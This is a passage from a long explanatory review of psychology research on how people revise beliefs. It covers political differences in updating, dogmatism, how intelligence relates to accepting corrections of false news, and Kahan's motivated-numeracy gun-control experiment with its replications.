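The abstract's *d* of only 0.05 probably comes from pooling the two samples. About half of the conservatives but only about a quarter of the liberals took part in the first study, where participants moved further, so pooling raises the conservatives' average and hides part of the gap. Combining the published averages in this way gives a *d* of about 0.04. The figures of 0.10 and 0.11 are better estimates because they compare people who saw the same evidence. Both are below what psychologists call a small effect.

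Extremism, which the team scored as distance from the midpoint of the left–right scale, mattered about as little. Across both studies combined, people one standard deviation more extreme moved about 1.5 points less on average, and people one standard deviation more conservative moved about one point less. People on the far right were often the least likely to move, but on economic issues the far left moved least. The result for conservatism also depended on how the team measured it. People who called themselves conservative moved slightly less, but people with conservative feelings about twelve specific topics, such as abortion and patriotism, moved as much as anyone else.

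The rivals agreed on all these numbers but not on what they meant. Those who believe the right is more rigid could point to a gap that appeared twice and never ran the other way, while those who believe the two sides are equally rigid could point out that the gap was close to zero. This seems typical of adversarial collaborations. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects and found that they rarely gave up their original theory, though many came away with a more detailed understanding of the problem.

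### What the score rewards

The rival researchers' agreement shows that none of them thought the measure was biased against their side, but not that a high score means good reasoning.

The score combines responses to welcome and unwelcome evidence. If a conservative reads that Republican governors are good for the economy and moves from 70 to 90, the score counts that as 20 points of open-mindedness. Only some of the claims a person saw would have contradicted what they thought, so the average shift is a poor measure of how people treat disconfirming evidence.

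The evidence in the first study was also thin. It was one sentence that repeated the claim almost word for word and added the name of a university. The average participant started near 45 and moved up by about 19 points. If the ratings are read as probabilities, the average participant treated the sentence as roughly 2-to-1 evidence for the claim. That might be about right for a university study the reader knows nothing else about, but nobody can say what the correct ratio is. A reader who moved 5 points because the sentence gave no method or numbers would score lower than one who moved 40, but might be the better reasoner.

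Some people probably changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers wanted, a problem that Seetahul and Greitemeyer raised about asking the same question before and after. Bowes and colleagues list this among their limitations. *Thinking about Believing*, the gene-editing experiment, reports the same concern about its own before-and-after design, but 62% of one group and 52% of the other did not change their answer, so repeating a question does not make everyone comply. In the second of the two political studies, richer evidence went with smaller shifts, which is odd if people were weighing its content. However, the samples differed, and some claims started with higher ratings, which left less room for an increase.

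Counting how many points people move also makes confident people look rigid, as it did with the teacher who was 95% sure of the reading programme. People at the political extremes presumably give more ratings near the ends of the scale, so they should move fewer points even if they reason perfectly. Bowes and colleagues ran additional models that accounted for people's initial beliefs, but the slopes in the table don't account for them. The 1.5-point gap is small enough that differences in initial beliefs could explain all of it.

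### Tasks with a known answer

Some experiments avoid part of this problem by using questions with known answers. In *Closed-minded cognition*, Sinclair, Stanley and Seli (2020) gave 120 statements to 123 Americans and then to another 155. Eighty were popular myths, such as the idea that salt makes a pot of water boil faster. Participants said whether each statement was true and how sure they were, and then learned the right answer. They took a test on half the statements the same day and on the other half a week later. The researchers looked only at statements that a person had first got wrong, so every change of answer was an improvement.

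People who scored high on a questionnaire measuring right-wing authoritarianism (obedience to leaders and hostility to those who break social norms) corrected fewer of their errors in both samples. In the same-day test, they did especially badly on myths they had believed with some confidence. They had also been more confident in their initial answers, which were less often correct. Conservatism itself made no significant difference, which suggests that studies that found conservatives to be rigid may sometimes have detected the effect of authoritarianism instead.

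The result may not reflect willingness to revise beliefs. Sinclair and colleagues told participants to base their test answers on the feedback, so a wrong answer could mean that someone had either rejected the correction or forgotten it. They note that a meta-analysis linked authoritarian attitudes to weaker reasoning ability, and their main models tested each trait separately. The correlation between authoritarianism and correction in the first sample was only −0.20.

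Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, used a task that needs almost no memory. Participants saw two flickering patches and chose the one with more dots. They then saw another burst of dots before rating their confidence in the choice. When the choice was wrong, the new dots were disconfirming evidence and should have lowered confidence. The computer adjusted the difficulty for each person so that everyone's initial choices were right about 71% of the time. The number of dots had no bearing on anyone's politics.

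Afterwards participants filled in questionnaires about politics. In samples of 381 and 417 Americans, those who were most dogmatic and intolerant of opposing opinions lowered their confidence less than others when the new dots showed they were wrong, but raised it as much as everyone else when the dots showed they were right. The dogmatic participants came from both ends of the political spectrum. More conservative participants also lowered their confidence less in the first sample, but not in the second.

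The pattern best fitted a model in which making a choice adds to a person's confidence in it. In this model, dogmatic people gave the new dots normal weight but started out more confident in their choice. Motives to defend a group cannot explain this, so people do seem to have some general resistance to revising beliefs. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* reports that people who judge their own accuracy poorly in such tasks are also especially unlikely to be influenced by what the rest of the population thinks about issues they see as moral. But in the study by Rollwage and colleagues, how people handled disconfirming dots accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in dogmatism in one sample and 0.8% in the other. That is too little to predict how someone will argue about immigration from how they judge dots.

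### Extreme opinions in the laboratory and over the years

Experiments in Poland found a clearer difference between extremists and moderates than the American studies did. Kossowska and Knorr (2026), in *Facts Won't Save Us*, report that they and their colleagues gave people strong arguments against their own positions on topics such as abortion and immigration, while a control group did an unrelated task for the same length of time. The control group's beliefs hardly changed. Among those who read the arguments, people near the political centre changed their beliefs most and people at either end least.

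This is a better test of how people treat disconfirming evidence, because all the evidence was unwelcome and the control group rules out drift. It is still open to the objection about confident people.

In this research, right-wing Poles were slightly more willing to revise their beliefs than left-wing Poles, the reverse of the American gap. Kossowska and Knorr suggest that people become less defensive when their beliefs feel secure, and that right-wing beliefs felt secure in Poland after years of right-wing populist government. This is plausible, but the experiments did not manipulate how secure people felt. Still, the reversal shows that a gap of a few points between left and right in one country in 2022 is a poor basis for a claim about conservatives in general.

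Researchers dispute whether extremists also change their beliefs less over the long run. In *Persistent beliefs*, Zwicker, van Prooijen and Krouwel (2020) surveyed two samples, of 397 and 291 people, and those at the extremes reported more stable beliefs than moderates did. Such reports are weak evidence because people often misremember what they used to think, as the spanking study showed. Zwicker and colleagues also reanalysed a study that tracked people's ideology over time, and concluded that extremism predicts stability.

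Nadav Klein and Olga Stavrova reached the opposite conclusion in *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* (2023). They used surveys in which the same people answered the same questions repeatedly, in the United States and, for up to 13 years, in the Netherlands. On five of eight American issues, people who began at either extreme changed their views more than moderates did, and on gay rights they changed less. In the Dutch data they changed more on every issue except euthanasia. They mostly moved towards the middle. When Klein and Stavrova asked 283 other people to predict whether someone with extreme views would change, most predicted the opposite of what the surveys showed.

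Regression to the mean, which makes unusually extreme answers look milder the next time, could produce much of this. Klein and Stavrova reply that related attitudes changed together, which random errors would not cause. That is a reasonable check, but answers given in one sitting can share an error, for instance if a bad mood makes someone harsher on several related questions. The surveys also did not record what evidence people met between waves. Someone who becomes less opposed to redistribution over ten years may have read a good argument, married someone who supports it or lost a job.

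### Whether revision is a trait

People who call someone open-minded usually mean a lasting trait that should show up on any topic. Bowes and colleagues could check this because each participant revised three or four different beliefs. They calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between people rather than between one person's scores on different topics. It would be 1 if each person revised every belief by their own fixed amount, and 0 if one revision didn't help predict the same person's others.

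Differences between people accounted for 0.25 of the variation in belief revision in the first study and 0.24 in the second. Differences between topics accounted for about 1%, and the other three quarters came from noise and from how particular people reacted to particular claims. Any two of a person's revisions therefore correlate at roughly 0.25, so how far people moved on the economy accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how far they moved on the simple-mindedness of presidents.

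This does not rule out a trait. A single question from a personality questionnaire often correlates no better with the other questions, so psychologists average many questions to get a usable measure. With the figures above, the average of four revisions would have a reliability of about 0.57, and reaching 0.8, a common standard, would take about twelve. Noise of this size also slightly shrinks the measured gaps between groups. Correcting for it would raise the difference between liberals and conservatives from a *d* of 0.11 to about 0.15, which is equivalent to roughly two points on an IQ scale.

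Openness to evidence may not explain all of the shared quarter, however. Someone who tends to agree with experimenters, or to use the full 0–100 scale, will show large shifts on every topic. Participants also rated everything in one session, so the studies can't show whether people who changed their ratings readily that day would do so a month later.

There is better evidence that the same person can be open on one subject and closed on another. In the Polish research, people revised nonpolitical beliefs more than political ones, whichever side they were on. *Neural correlates of belief change in political and non-political domains* (2026) found the same difference in 43 people with firm left-wing views, who read counterarguments in a brain scanner. Those who resisted change more had more activity in a part of the frontal cortex involved in thinking about oneself, although 43 people is a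 small sample for relating brain activity to differences between individuals.

Whether people revise their beliefs also depends on the setting. In two survey experiments reported in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, Kim found that partisans accepted evidence for either side when nothing in the survey stirred up their feelings. A study that tests people only in a calm setting, or only in a hostile one, can mistake the effect of the setting for a difference in character.

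This limits the correlations that any study of ability can find. Even if general openness to evidence exists and an intelligence test measured it perfectly, the test would correlate at only about 0.5 with how far people revised their belief on any one topic, given an intraclass correlation of 0.25.

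## Intelligence and the correction of false news reports

Psychologists who study corrections to the news have measured reasoning ability and belief revision in the same people. Their experiments also provide an approximate standard for how much people should revise their beliefs. Readers who learn that a report was false should end up thinking roughly what they would have thought without it, and researchers can estimate this from a comparison group that never sees the false report.

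### Why a retracted falsehood lingers

When a false news report is corrected, most readers don't fully undo the beliefs it gave them. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave participants a news report that blamed a warehouse fire on careless storage of volatile materials, and later withdrew that explanation. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* recounts that participants acknowledged the retraction but still relied on the careless storage when they answered questions about the fire. This is called the continued influence effect, and Connor-Desai and Reimers (2019) note in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* that it persists even in people who demonstrably remember the correction.

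One explanation is that readers fail to integrate the correction. They build a mental picture of the event as they read, and a correction works only if they notice that it conflicts with this picture and then revise it. Retracting the cause of a fire leaves the story incomplete. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, write that people may prefer a complete but false story to a true but incomplete one. This would explain why corrections work better when they supply another cause, such as arson.

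The other explanation is selective retrieval. On this account, memory holds both the falsehood and the correction, and they compete. Remembering the correction also brings the falsehood to mind, but the falsehood can come to mind alone. It then feels familiar, and people mistake familiarity for truth, so a reader who fully understood a correction could still be misled a week later.

Both could be true, but they suggest different roles for ability. If integration is the problem, people who reason well and can handle more information at once should cope better with corrections. If retrieval is the problem, the ability to recall details and suppress the first answer that comes to mind should matter more.

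Recent evidence leans towards the integration account. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 74 Australian students read 12 short news stories. They then scored how far the students' later judgments relied on the original claim, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.70 without a correction, 0.55 when a second article gave a different cause, and 0.49 when that article also reminded readers of the original claim. If familiarity were the main problem, the reminder should have increased reliance on the claim. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, examined the mental pictures that 435 readers formed of a news event, and also report evidence for integration.

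### The nurse who had not stolen drugs

In the best-known study of intelligence and corrections, *‘Fake news’* (2017), De keersmaecker and Roets asked 390 people online to read about Nathalie, an invented nurse. Some read that she had been stealing drugs from her hospital and selling them to pay for designer clothes. They rated her on traits such as trustworthiness and sincerity, took a short ability test, and then learned that the accusation was untrue and rated her again. De keersmaecker and Roets compared these new ratings with those of people who had never read the accusation.

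Fradera (2017) reports in *Fake news leaves a lasting impression on the less smart* that almost everyone's rating of Nathalie recovered most of the way after the retraction, rising by an average of 50 points. People who scored at least one standard deviation below average on the ability test still rated her about ten points lower than the others did, while high scorers rated her much as the comparison group did. De keersmaecker and Roets also controlled for authoritarianism and need for closure (a dislike of ambiguity), and the link with ability remained.

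However, the ability test was a ten-word vocabulary test, which measured learned knowledge (crystallised intelligence) rather than fluid intelligence. It may also have measured how carefully people read. Participants also had no evidence to weigh, because the text stated that Nathalie was a thief and then that she was not.

It is also unclear how often such impressions linger. Mickelberg and colleagues ran three experiments in which people read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them dull (he sings in the car) and one of them damaging (he had an affair with his best friend's wife). After a retraction, the damaging statement still influenced opinions of John in one experiment, but people discounted it completely in the other two. These experiments did not test intelligence, so they don't contradict the 2017 result, but they suggest that retracted claims about a stranger often have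 little lingering influence for intelligence to explain.

### The working-time project in Estonia

Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, used a test of reasoning and a topic closer to ordinary news. They invented a pilot project in which employees of an Estonian technology company could choose their own working hours. The comparison group read a neutral article about it. The experimental group read a longer version that called the project a failure and claimed that employees worked late in the evening, became less efficient and cost the company money.

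Everyone then answered eight questions about their attitude to such schemes on a seven-point scale, and took a ten-item test of deductive reasoning. One item of this type states that if the oil drips or the engine whirrs, then the pedal is depressed, and that the oil is dripping. The participant picks the conclusion that follows (the pedal is depressed) from five options. Next, the experimental group read a correction from an invented fact-checking website. The correction blamed the false article on careless journalism, attributed the losses to expired supply contracts, and quoted an expert with a more balanced view of the scheme. Finally, both groups rated their attitudes again.

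The first experiment had 355 participants, mostly students, and the second had 725 from a more varied online sample. The last two rows of the table come from Hutmacher and colleagues' regression coefficients and give the expected change in attitude after the correction, beyond any change in the comparison group.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups before the correction (*d*) | 0.54 | 0.35 |
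| Gap after the correction (*d*) | 0.23 | 0.13 (could be chance) |
| Slope of attitude change on reasoning score (β) | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Expected change, seven of ten items right | 0.30 points | 0.17 points |
| Expected change, all ten right | 0.47 points | 0.33 points |

People with a perfect score on the reasoning test therefore changed their attitudes by about a sixth of a point more than people who scored seven, which is roughly equal to moving one step on one of the eight attitude questions. But nobody's attitudes changed much in this experiment, because the false article had not changed them much to begin with. Compared with the size of the whole correction, the difference was substantial. In the first experiment, the best reasoners changed their attitudes about one and a half times as much as those who scored seven, and in the second, almost twice as much.

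The slopes look much less useful for predicting what individuals will do. If we read them as correlations, reasoning scores account for 2% to 3% of the variation in how much people changed their views. Someone who reasons better than average would have about a 55% chance of changing their views more than average.

### How firm the result is

The second experiment provides most of the evidence. Showing that ability helps people use a correction requires a stronger link between reasoning and attitude change among people who read one than among people who did not. In the first experiment, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (*p* = 0.064). The link within the corrected group did pass (*p* = 0.044), but Hutmacher and colleagues had planned to use a stricter threshold because they were running several tests, and they dropped the plan because earlier studies had not done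 so. The link would have failed almost any stricter threshold. They then recruited a sample large enough to detect an effect of the size they had seen, and both the difference between groups (*p* = 0.022) and the link within the corrected group (*p* = 0.001) passed.

In both experiments, reasoning scores predicted how far people's views moved, but not how much of the false article's influence remained at the end. The study of Nathalie had found that more able people finished closer to the comparison group, but these experiments did not clearly show that.

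Perhaps good reasoners had absorbed the false article more thoroughly and so had more to revise. Their larger revisions would then show good comprehension of both texts rather than a special readiness to admit error. The final gap may also have been too small for the experiments to show which readers accounted for it. The comparison group was also an imperfect benchmark, because the correction mentioned early successes and more satisfied employees, which the neutral article had left out. A reader who believed the correction therefore had good reason to end up more favourable than the comparison group.

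Hutmacher and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys thinking hard, by asking participants to rate themselves on statements such as "I would prefer more complicated problems over simple problems". Need for cognition had no significant effect on how far people revised their views in either experiment, even after the researchers replaced a 4-item questionnaire with the standard 16-item one. In the second experiment, reasoning ability mattered most among people who did not much enjoy thinking and made no significant difference among those who enjoyed it most. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, had not seen it in the first experiment and could not explain it, so they advise caution in interpreting it.

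Enjoying thinking may have had no main effect because people who enjoy it put more effort into forming an opinion. Earlier research suggests that this effort makes their opinions harder to change, which could cancel out any extra attention they give to a correction. The correction may also have been so simple that even people who don't enjoy thinking understood it. Dolan (2024), in *High fluid intelligence boosts ability to accept corrected misinformation*, takes the result to mean that the ability to reason matters more than the motivation to engage. That goes too far, because a questionnaire about enjoying hard problems does not measure how motivated someone was to read a particular fact-check.

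### Working memory and reading skill

If people fail to integrate corrections with what they first read, then working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information, should matter. A reader has to keep the old claim and the correction in mind together to see that one cancels the other. Brydges, Gignac and Ecker (2018), in *Working memory capacity, short-term memory capacity, and the continued influence effect*, found that people with greater working memory capacity relied less on retracted claims.

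The finding did not hold up well. Sanderson, Gignac and Ecker (2021), two of whom worked on the 2018 study, found in *Working memory capacity, removal efficiency and event specific memory* that neither working memory capacity nor the ability to clear information out of working memory predicted reliance on retracted claims. How well people remembered the reports did predict it. When Sanderson and colleagues reanalysed the 2018 data, the original link was no longer significant.

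McIlhiney, Gignac and colleagues (2023), in *Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation*, suspected that earlier tests had measured the wrong thing, so they tested how well people update what they are holding in mind. In one task, letters appeared one at a time, and participants pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one three places earlier. The 255 students also read eight news reports, four of which later retracted a claim about the cause of an event, such as the claim that a chemical spill had killed fish in a river.

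Students who did better on the three updating tasks relied less on the retracted claims, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.28. After McIlhiney and colleagues adjusted for measurement noise, the estimated relationship was much stronger (β = −0.54), because the scores for reliance on retracted claims had a reliability of only 0.57. Before adjustment, reliance on retracted claims correlated more strongly with memory for incidental details of the reports (−0.46) than with any of the updating tasks, but McIlhiney and colleagues had not measured this memory well enough to add it to their model.

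In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, working memory again predicted none of the answers on the questionnaire, but students with better vocabulary and reading comprehension relied less on claims that a later article had corrected. The study is only weak evidence that working memory plays no role, because it had just 74 students and its two working memory tests had reliabilities of 0.31 and 0.35.

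Together, these results most consistently suggest that people who understand and remember what they read are better at using a correction to it. The support for a role of raw intelligence is less consistent. Wong and colleagues count the ten-word test in the Nathalie experiment as a measure of reading skill too. People who reason well may well also tend to read well, but none of these studies separated the two.

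### From corrected news to changing one's mind

Journalists have drawn bolder conclusions. Pacific Standard's *Dull Minds Are Gullible to Fake News* attributes the lingering effect of false news to a condition "commonly known as stupidity". Scientific American's *Cognitive Ability and Vulnerability to Fake News* is more careful and calls low cognitive ability a possible major risk factor. Travers's claim in Psychology Today goes the other way, from belief updating to intelligence.

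Hutmacher and colleagues' slopes allow a rough estimate of how much a reader's response to a correction indicates about their intelligence. If a reader's attitude shifts one standard deviation more than average after a correction, the best guess is that they would score about two and a half points above average on an IQ scale. That estimate may be too low, because the experiment used a single topic. If people are as inconsistent across topics as they were in the political studies (a correlation of about 0.25), a reader one standard deviation above average in the general tendency to accept corrections would be expected to score about five points above average. Asking someone a few questions from the reasoning test would be a far better way to gauge their intelligence.

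The larger difficulty is that these experiments measured how people revise attitudes they have only just formed. Hutmacher and colleagues chose flexible working hours because they expected few people to have strong opinions or much knowledge about them. The study took about a quarter of an hour, so participants' attitudes were a few minutes old and rested on one article about a company they had never heard of. No participant had argued for the attitude in public or had friends who held it. Hutmacher told Dolan that it would be important to extend the research to contested topics such as climate change.

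Having a stake in the outcome can change how people respond to a correction. Mickelberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Thorson in which a fictional politician was falsely accused of accepting donations from a convicted felon. After the correction, the accusation still lowered people's opinion of the politician, but only when the politician belonged to the party they opposed. These people understood the correction when it cleared a politician from their own party.

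The experiments on neutral topics show that ability helps people integrate a correction, but they cannot show whether it makes people willing to give up a view they hold dear. Participants had no beliefs to defend about an Estonian company's working hours, so that topic cannot test the prediction that better reasoners are more skilled at defending their beliefs. Testing it requires a subject on which people have already taken sides, and Kahan and his colleagues chose gun control.

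## The gun-control data problem and whether numerical skill magnifies bias

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tried to explain why opinion surveys find that educated Americans disagree with each other more than other Americans do on several issues. If Americans disagree about climate change because many of them can't follow the evidence, those who can follow it should disagree less. Kahan and colleagues suspected that people with strong reasoning skills use them to defend their own side, and they designed a data problem to test this. The experiment became the best-known evidence that ability makes partisan bias worse, and many other researchers have since repeated it.

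### Issues on which educated people disagree more

*The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* summarises an earlier survey by Kahan, one of the surveys behind the puzzle. Americans who knew more science were, if anything, slightly less concerned about climate change. Concern depended mainly on cultural outlook, and the gap in concern between people with different outlooks was wider among those who knew more science. Researchers call this a funnel pattern, because the lines for left and right spread apart on a graph as education rises.

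Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, checked how general the pattern is by looking at six topics in the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a large national survey of Americans. They measured education in three ways: highest qualification, whether the person had taken science at both school and college, and score on a science knowledge test.

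| Topic | People | Left and right were further apart among people with more... |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | Qualifications, science courses, science knowledge |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Qualifications, science courses, science knowledge |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | Qualifications, science courses |
| Climate change | 141 | Science courses, science knowledge |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | None of these |
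| Genetically modified food | 835 | None of these |

On evolution, each step to the right on a seven-point political scale went with lower odds of accepting the science. Among people who had taken science courses, each step multiplied the odds by a further 0.76. Differences by religious outlook widened in a similar way on evolution, the Big Bang and stem cells.

Genetically modified food was also controversial, but it had not become a dispute between left and right, and educated people were no more divided about it than others. So education does not simply make people more opinionated. The climate result is less reliable than the others because it comes from only 141 people, who were told to assume climate change was happening and then asked how much it concerned them.

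Drummond and Fischhoff offer several explanations. Educated people may be better at defending the conclusions they want. Their confidence may grow faster than their knowledge, which would explain why earlier studies found the same funnel among people who merely thought they knew a lot. They may also be more likely to know which position their party has taken. Researchers cannot use a survey to tell which explanation is right, because it records what people believe and not how they came to believe it. To test the first explanation, researchers have to give people the same evidence and see how they use it.

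### The skin cream table

In spring 2013 Kahan and colleagues recruited 1,111 American adults and showed about half of them the results of an invented medical trial. Some patients with a rash had used a new skin cream for two weeks and others had not. Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. They saw only the four counts in the first two columns below.

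| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

The correct way to read a table like this is to compare the share of patients who got better in each group. Of the patients who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the cream did harm. Most people take one of two shortcuts instead. Some see that about three times as many users got better as got worse (223 against 75), and ignore the patients who got better without the cream. Others see that more than twice as many patients got better with the cream as without it (223 against 107), and overlook that more than twice as many used it.

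Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts gave the wrong answer. They swapped the column headings for about half of these participants, so that 223 users got worse and 75 got better. The arithmetic stayed the same, but the correct answer was now that the cream helped.

All 1,111 participants also took a nine-question numeracy test, on which the average score was 3.7. The table was harder than most of the test questions. Across the whole experiment, 59% of people chose the wrong answer, which is worse than random guessing. On the skin cream tables, even people who got at least four numeracy questions right were correct only 48% of the time. Only the top tenth, who got seven or more right, reached 75%. Liberals and conservatives did equally well on these tables.

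### The same numbers about guns

The other participants saw the same four numbers in a problem about a city government deciding whether to ban people from carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows were cities with and without such a ban, and the columns were cities where crime had gone down or up. In one version the correct reading was that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban, and in the other that it was more likely to fall.

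The labels gave people a reason to like or dislike the quick answer. When the correct reading was that crime rose, the quick answer was that the ban had worked, which would please most liberals and give conservatives more reason to look again. In the other version, the quick answer pleased conservatives.

Kahan and colleagues tested whether the gap between the two sides narrows as skill rises, as the science comprehension thesis predicts, or widens, as their own identity-protective cognition thesis predicts.

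To measure partisan bias, the researchers compared people whose politics fit the correct answer with people whose politics conflicted with it. Among people who got three numeracy questions right, the first group was 25 percentage points (±10) more likely to read the table correctly. Among people who got seven right, the difference was 45 points (±14). The gap widened because numerate people did much better than others when the correct answer fit their politics, but hardly any better when it conflicted with them.

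| Who read the table | What it showed | Gain in accuracy from scoring seven instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | The ban cut crime (welcome) | 32 points (± 20) |
| Conservative Republicans | The ban raised crime (welcome) | 21 points (± 16) |
| Liberal Democrats | The ban raised crime (unwelcome) | 11 points (± 20) |
| Conservative Republicans | The ban cut crime (unwelcome) | 3 points (± 16) |

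All four gains are positive, so even in this experiment there is no sign that skill made people worse at reading evidence against their side. Averaged over the four rows, numerate people were about 17 points more accurate. But the gap between how people treated welcome and unwelcome evidence grew with skill.

Kahan and colleagues attribute this to when people stop thinking. Someone who likes what the table seems to show at first glance has no reason to look further. Someone who dislikes it looks harder, but will find the right answer only if they are numerate. The researchers point out that if partisans had simply ticked the answer their side favours, people with low numeracy would have done as well as anyone on tables whose correct answer suited their side, but they did not.

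The statistical evidence for the widening was modest. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as low as 4 points. Few participants scored high on numeracy, so the estimates for numerate people also depended on a model of the whole sample. If about a tenth of those who saw a gun table scored seven or more, there were roughly 55 such people, or 14 for each combination of political side and version of the table.

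Unexpectedly, people with average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the table showed that the ban raised crime than when it showed that the ban lowered crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people across the spectrum expected a gun ban to fail. If so, expectations can affect how someone reads a table even without group loyalty. That would support critics who say that the design confuses political identity with prior belief.

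The experiment also didn't measure belief revision, because participants never said how effective they thought gun bans were, before or after seeing the table. Someone who read the table correctly would have had little reason to change their mind, since the difference between the two groups of cities is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047) and cities that ban concealed handguns probably differ from other cities in many ways. Misreading the table is the greater danger. A liberal who takes evidence against gun bans as evidence for them will become more confident while sincerely trying to follow the data, and a conservative can make the opposite mistake with the opposite table. People's views could move further apart in this way without anyone refusing to consider the evidence.

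### Why it might pay to side with one's group

Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that serves to keep a person in good standing with people who share their values. Kahan and colleagues argue that it makes sense for the individual. One voter's opinion on climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, so being wrong does that voter no harm. But if the opinion has become a sign of group membership, a voter who holds an opinion the group rejects can lose friends, reputation and even work. On this view, partisans who explain away a study are competently serving their own interests. The harm comes when everyone does it, because the public then fails to agree on facts that it needs. Kahan and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders each gain by grazing more animals and together ruin the pasture.

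Kahan and colleagues expect numerical skill to magnify bias only rarely. Americans do not split along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and on such questions people with more scientific understanding make better use of the evidence. Teaching more science will therefore not end disputes in which people's positions on a factual question signal which group they belong to. Kahan and colleagues recommend keeping factual questions from taking on that meaning.

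The argument is strongest for beliefs that people can't act on alone. Drummond and Fischhoff contrast the Big Bang, which has little role in everyday life, with vaccination, where parents who follow their group may put their own children at risk. The argument also depends on people actually believing what their group believes, when they could just keep quiet or pretend to agree. Kahan answers that the process is largely unconscious. Someone who has learned over many years to find the group's view convincing will find it convincing even in an anonymous online survey. That is plausible, but the table experiment can't show that social rewards caused the bias, because it offered none.

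Whether identity protection counts as good reasoning depends on the goal. Interpreting data this way may help people keep their friends' approval, but it will leave them with less accurate beliefs, because Bayes' rule doesn't take that approval into account.

### How partisans judged a reasoning test

Kahan's other experiment on the subject asked partisans whether the CRT is a valid test of open-mindedness and gave them no numbers to misread. The 1,750 American adults who took part in July 2012 answered on a six-point scale. A control group read only that psychologists consider the test valid, and the other two groups also read which side of the climate debate had scored higher.

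| Average agreement that the test is valid | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Told nothing about who scores higher | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Told that people who accept climate change score higher | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Told that climate sceptics score higher | 2.6 | 3.1 |

The two sides were about equally biased. Left-leaning people rated the test 0.86 points lower when it favoured the other side than when it favoured their own, and right-leaning people rated it 0.75 points lower. They also scored similarly on the test itself, which counts against the idea that conservatives reflect less.

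Kahan reported that bias was strongest among the best scorers, but this was clearly true in only one of the two biased conditions. Among people told that sceptics score higher, the gap between left and right in their views of the test was 28 points wider for those who got two questions right than for those who got none (give or take 19). Among people told the opposite, it was only 8 points wider, which could be chance. Low scorers in that condition were also sharply divided.

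Careful reading might explain this difference. Low scorers may have skimmed past the less expected claim that sceptics do better, and so not noticed what the test implied about their side. Kahan's hypothesis partly depends on this, since he expected reflective people to be less likely to misunderstand the question. If so, the result shows that attentive people respond more to what they read, which is a weaker claim than that they are better at defending their beliefs.

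It is also hard to say what an unbiased answer would have been. In *Motivated system 2 reasoning*, a post on the blog of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan says he thinks psychologists are wrong to use the CRT as a test of open-mindedness. If so, the partisans who rejected it as a test of open-mindedness reached the right conclusion, though perhaps for a bad reason. Someone confident that climate sceptics are mistaken also has some grounds to doubt such a test if sceptics do well on it.

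### Whether other researchers found the same thing

The term "motivated numeracy" can refer to the finding that partisans read a table more accurately when the result suits them, or to the finding that this gap is wider among numerate people. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) write in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect but found no greater polarization among numerate people. Other researchers would call that a failed replication.

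Connor and colleagues recruited 746 people online, most of them British, and used the same numbers as the original study. Their political table was about whether stricter entry rules made recent immigrants more or less radical. Only 43% of participants read their table correctly, again worse than chance. People did better when the result suited their political outlook, but this gap was no wider among more numerate participants (*p* = 0.72 on one measure of outlook and 0.87 on another).

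The test had weaknesses. Connor and colleagues ran out of money before recruiting the 1,600 participants they had planned. Everyone spent ten minutes researching the topic online beforehand, which may have changed how they approached the table. The average numeracy score was 5.4 out of 7, so the questions could barely distinguish people who were good with numbers from those who were very good, among whom the original effect was largest.

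Kahan and Peters repeated their experiment in 2017 with 1,596 people and found the same result, as did Nurse and Grant, an independent team, with 504 Australians and data about climate change. Lind and colleagues (2022) found the partisan gap but did not find that numerical skill widened it. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 1,015 people who judged data on the effects of taking in refugees. In that study, 69.3% read the table correctly when the answer suited their views and 50.5% when it did not, and numerate people were no more biased than others. A replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) had mixed results. It was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their analysis plan before they collected data, so that they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

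In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) showed 1,114 Democrats and Republicans tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. The two parties differed little in how often they read each table correctly, and none of the differences was statistically significant. These topics were among the most bitterly disputed in American politics at the time, so a political topic does not guarantee partisan misreading.

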